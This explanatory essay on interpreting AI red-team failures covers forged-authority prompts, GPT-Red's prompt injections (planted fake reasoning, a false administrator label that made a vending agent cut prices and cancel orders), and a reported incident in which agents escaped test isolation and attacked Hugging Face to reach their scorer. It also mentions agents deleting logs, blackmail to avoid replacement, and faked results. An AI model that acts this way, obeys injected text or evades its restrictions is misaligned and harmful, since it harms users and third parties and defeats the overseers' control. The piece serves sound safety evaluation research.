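Suppose a coding agent deletes error logs in 60% of runs when its instructions include the sentence "leave no trace of failed attempts", and in 5% of runs without it. The tester adds the sentence to ordinary coding tasks, and the agent deletes logs in 30% of them. The sentence evidently causes most of the deletions, and the original scenario adds to its effect. The deletions could still be a fault in the agent, because a customer could write the same sentence and mean only that the finished code should be tidy. The tester therefore has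 to find out whether customers write anything similar.

A tester can run the same kind of comparison on an impossible task by making the task solvable and leaving everything else unchanged. If the misconduct stops, the impossibility triggered it, and the agent has a defect that matters wherever people assign impossible tasks by mistake.

### Whether the defect affects ordinary inputs

The strongest objection to treating most unrealistic failures as evidence is that the system's defect, though real, may affect almost no input except $x$. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that it may fail on a few for reasons that apply to no others, as with the doctored timestamps that worried Roger.

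One way to test this is to make the input more ordinary step by step and check each time whether the system still fails. The message from the night-shift pharmacist had four unusual elements: a lost manual, unreachable colleagues, a four-minute deadline and a letter from the developer suspending the usual rules. Each can be present or absent, which gives 16 versions. If the model fails even when only the lost manual remains, the failure will probably occur with real pharmacists. If it fails in all eight versions that contain the letter and in none of the others, the model is accepting a claim of authority that it cannot check. Anyone who wants to misuse the model can write such a letter, even though few honest users will send one.

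Making a failing input more realistic sometimes requires a new search, because most small changes to an optimised string stop it from working. For example, Boreiko and colleagues' attacks kept most of their success when the search itself had to stay within the N-gram limit. Realism seems to make little difference to some behaviours, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's reward hacking.

The tester also needs to know what ordinary inputs look like. *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* attributes much of the strangeness of real deployment to common prompting techniques and to choices and bugs in the software around the model. Some coding agents run in loops, so a tester who deleted the repetitions from a prompt to make it more realistic would make it less like what those agents see. Product logs, where available, are a better guide than an impression of what people normally write.

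*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also cites Broomfield and colleagues, who describe how a model's safe behaviour can fail to carry over between prompts that mean the same thing but are structured differently. If a failure disappears after one rewording, the tester should try several others before concluding that the defect is narrow.

A weakness of relaxation is that the tester may start with one defect and end with another. For example, the odd prompt may work because of the forged letter, and the ordinary one because it asks about a rare drug. If every version in between also fails, a shared cause is more likely but not proven.

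Repairing the defect is a more direct test. The developer corrects whatever made the system fail on $x$, then measures failures on realistic cases that were not used in the repair. Suppose the model accepts forged authority in 5% of realistic test conversations. After training on the pharmacist's letter and similar forgeries, the rate falls to 1%. In a second copy, given the same amount of training on unrelated refusals, the rate falls only to 4%. The difference suggests that the contrived letter and the realistic forgeries exploited the same defect.

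The comparison copy is needed because almost any extra safety training may make a model more cautious. The developer should also check that the repaired model still accepts genuine authorisation, since a model that refuses everyone would pass the first test. STRIVE's retuned planner had this kind of problem, as it collided less in generated scenes but more in ordinary ones. ScenePilot's fine-tuning sharply reduced crashes on new routes, but those test scenes also came from scenario generators, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary traffic.

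If the repair doesn't affect realistic failures, the odd input may have been irrelevant to them, or the repair may have been too narrow. For example, a model that has only learned to reject one particular letter still has the defect.

### Inputs that an attacker can supply

For deliberate misuse, what matters is whether an attacker can get the input to the system, not how probable the input is in ordinary use. No customer will type a given adversarial suffix by accident, but an attacker who has found one that works can paste it into every message. In driving, a vandal could paint false lane markings on a road but could not easily alter the car's measurement of its own speed.

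Wallace and colleagues make this a condition of their search. OpenAI trained the model GPT-Red to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made another model follow the hidden instructions, and the defending models earned a reward for resisting and completing their original tasks. Both sides improved during training.

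Wallace and colleagues count an attack only if it is valid, meaning that it changes only what a real attacker could control. An outsider might control part of a web page but not the search tool that retrieves it. GPT-Red could edit a single tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions. In some tests, the attack also had to fit the expected format or a length limit. A mix of code and language models checked each attack, and invalid attacks received no reward.

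This realism constraint doesn't require the text to look natural. One of GPT-Red's most effective attacks imitates the defending model's private reasoning and includes a made-up policy that calls for the harmful action. The defending model then treats the planted text as its own earlier thoughts. Genuine web pages rarely contain such text, so a naturalness prior would steer the search away from it, even though anyone who can edit a page can put it there.

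Wallace and colleagues were less consistent about jailbreaks, where the attacker plays the user. They also rejected jailbreaks that did not resemble plausible user conversations. They intended this filter to stop the attacker from exploiting the scoring, and it may do so. But a real user can type an implausible conversation, so the filter also removes attacks that would meet the reachability condition.

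The condition covers what the attacker can change, but a complete threat model also has to cover what the attacker knows. GPT-Red could query the defending model a limited number of times. It sometimes had access to everything the model did after an attack, and often to the model's token probabilities. An outsider attacking a commercial agent would usually have access to much less.

Another test put GPT-Red closer to an outsider's position. An AI agent made by Andon Labs runs a vending machine business in OpenAI's office and deals with customers through a chat service. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The successful attack falsely labelled the message as coming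 from a trusted administrator, much like the pharmacist's letter. This is good evidence that a failure found in simulation can carry over to a working product, although most outsiders would have no simulation of the target.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which allows a partial repair test. The developers trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half, along with whole types of task, for testing. In these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every group and 89% in the best group. It also resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for a 2025 competition. One of those attacks was first graded as a success, but a human check overturned that grade.

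The result on human-written attacks is the most relevant, because it suggests that training on machine-made attacks helps against attacks by people. But the human-written attacks are a fixed collection, and people who could study GPT-5.6 might write better ones. GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in many ways besides this training. In a smaller controlled experiment, a model trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than copies trained against fixed attackers. This makes it more likely that training on the attacks contributed to GPT-5.6's result.

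These results don't show how often successful attacks occur in real use. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in a setting like the competition's, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. Wallace and colleagues note that even this rate overstates what real attackers could achieve, because the test left out the safeguards around the model. Suppose the rate is 4% and one web page in 100,000 contains such an attack. An agent that reads a million pages would encounter about ten attacks and follow 0.4 of them on average. The rarity of poisoned pages offers no protection if an attacker can message the agent directly, as at the vending machine.

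### How much a result should change our estimate

A realism constraint changes what a tester can learn from a search, whether or not it finds a failure. Suppose 20% of systems are defective, meaning they would fail on inputs that will occur in use, and the rest are sound. An unconstrained search finds a failure in 99% of the defective systems but also in 95% of the sound ones, because it can nearly always find some irrelevant way to satisfy the failure test. A constrained search finds a failure in 60% of the defective systems and 5% of the sound ones.

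If $D$ means that the system is defective and $F$ that the search found a failure, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F \mid D)\,P(D) + P(F \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}.$$

For the unconstrained search, this is $0.198 / (0.198 + 0.76)$, or about 21%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 systems.

| Search and result | Defective systems | Sound systems | Share defective |
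|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, failure found | 198 | 760 | 21% |
| Unconstrained, nothing found | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| Constrained, failure found | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Constrained, nothing found | 80 | 760 | 10% |

Constraining the search makes a failure stronger evidence, but it also makes finding no failure less reassuring. A failure from the constrained search raises the original estimate of 20% to 75%, while one from the unconstrained search barely changes it. If the search finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 10% after a constrained search and about 5% after an unconstrained one.

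The stronger reassurance is rarely available, though, because only 42 of the 1,000 systems pass the unconstrained search. By comparison, 840 pass the constrained search, including 80 of the 200 defective ones. A developer who treated passing the constrained search as proof of safety would release 40% of the defective systems.

Reducing false failures can strengthen the evidence from a failure more than improving the search does. If better judges and simulators cut the share of sound systems that the constrained search breaks from 5% to 1%, a failure would raise the estimated probability that the system is defective to about 94%. If the tester instead improved the search so that it broke 80% of defective systems and still 5% of sound ones, a failure would raise that probability only to 80%.

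An unrealistic failure is also stronger evidence of a defect if it survives a follow-up test. Suppose the tester relaxes every failure from the unconstrained search, and the failure survives in 60% of the defective systems and 5% of the sound ones. That leaves about 119 defective and 38 sound systems, so 76% are defective, almost the same share as for the constrained search. Discarding the unrealistic failures without relaxing them would have lost this information.

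The calculation assumes that the constrained search can still reach the relevant defects. If testers and designers overlook the same situation, for example by using a prior that contains no jaywalkers, the search might break only 5% of the systems with that defect, the same rate as for sound systems. Finding no failures would then leave the estimate at 20%.

Weak searches have a similar problem. If a search breaks 10% of defective systems and 8% of sound ones, finding nothing lowers the estimated probability that a system is defective only from 20% to 19.7%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team found none, especially if the team had limited access or resources. According to the report, the outcome can also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools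 the model can use.

Real testers do not know the rates this example assumes. They could estimate the rates by planting known defects in some copies of a system and running the same search on all of them, although planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. A developer would also combine the result with other evidence, such as incident records. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats that combination as a separate problem and examines how much weight one result deserves on its own when failures are rare.

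### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents escaped the restrictions that should have isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a partial check on the view, held by some sceptics, that AI agents seriously misbehave only in tests that researchers have contrived to make them misbehave.

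OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote the second report. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

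About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. METR understood that OpenAI had not built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The agents' instructions allowed them to attack only a designated piece of software, through one specified weakness. In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Some refused to take part for that reason, but over 90% of the agents already established on the board joined in.

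The incident counts against the sceptics' view in an important respect. Nobody had arranged for the agents to attack an outside company, and the company and its data were real. The agents also knew they were being tested, and this seems to have been part of their motive for misconduct rather than a reason to behave well. METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 appeared to want information about the program that would score them, or access to it.

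But the incident happened in a test that had some of the features people criticise in artificial scenarios. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are unintentionally impossible to attack in the permitted way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for several days, and without many of the safeguards in its products. A sceptic could therefore argue that agents behave like this only in tests. The agent that publicly attacked a matplotlib maintainer was not in a test, although its conduct was much less serious.

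OpenAI reports that before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If that figure counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700. This is strong evidence that being stuck contributed to the misconduct. However, it does not distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones, and stuck agents may also have had more time to find the board.

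Rerunning the same agents on solvable tasks would test the explanation directly. METR could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it warns that the model's analysis may contain errors or be too charitable to the agents.

OpenAI tested the effect of the missing safeguards with a new evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on the same benchmark. With the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the rate of compromise could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The rate in the July tests is therefore a poor estimate of the rate among customers. Even so, a hundredfold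 reduction from 10% would leave one run in 1,000, or about 20 in 20,000.

The two accounts also do not establish how common such misconduct is across the industry. METR's investigation did not cover whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This was therefore not an isolated case, but the rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many runs had no such incident.

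The incident does not confirm the blackmail result either. In the blackmail study, models threatened a person to avoid being replaced. In July, agents broke into computers, mostly to try to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly. This is closer to *PropensityBench*, where the permitted tool never works, and to the coding audits with an impossible test. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help other agents. That looks like the opposite of self-preservation, although many of the volunteers believed their own tasks were already lost.
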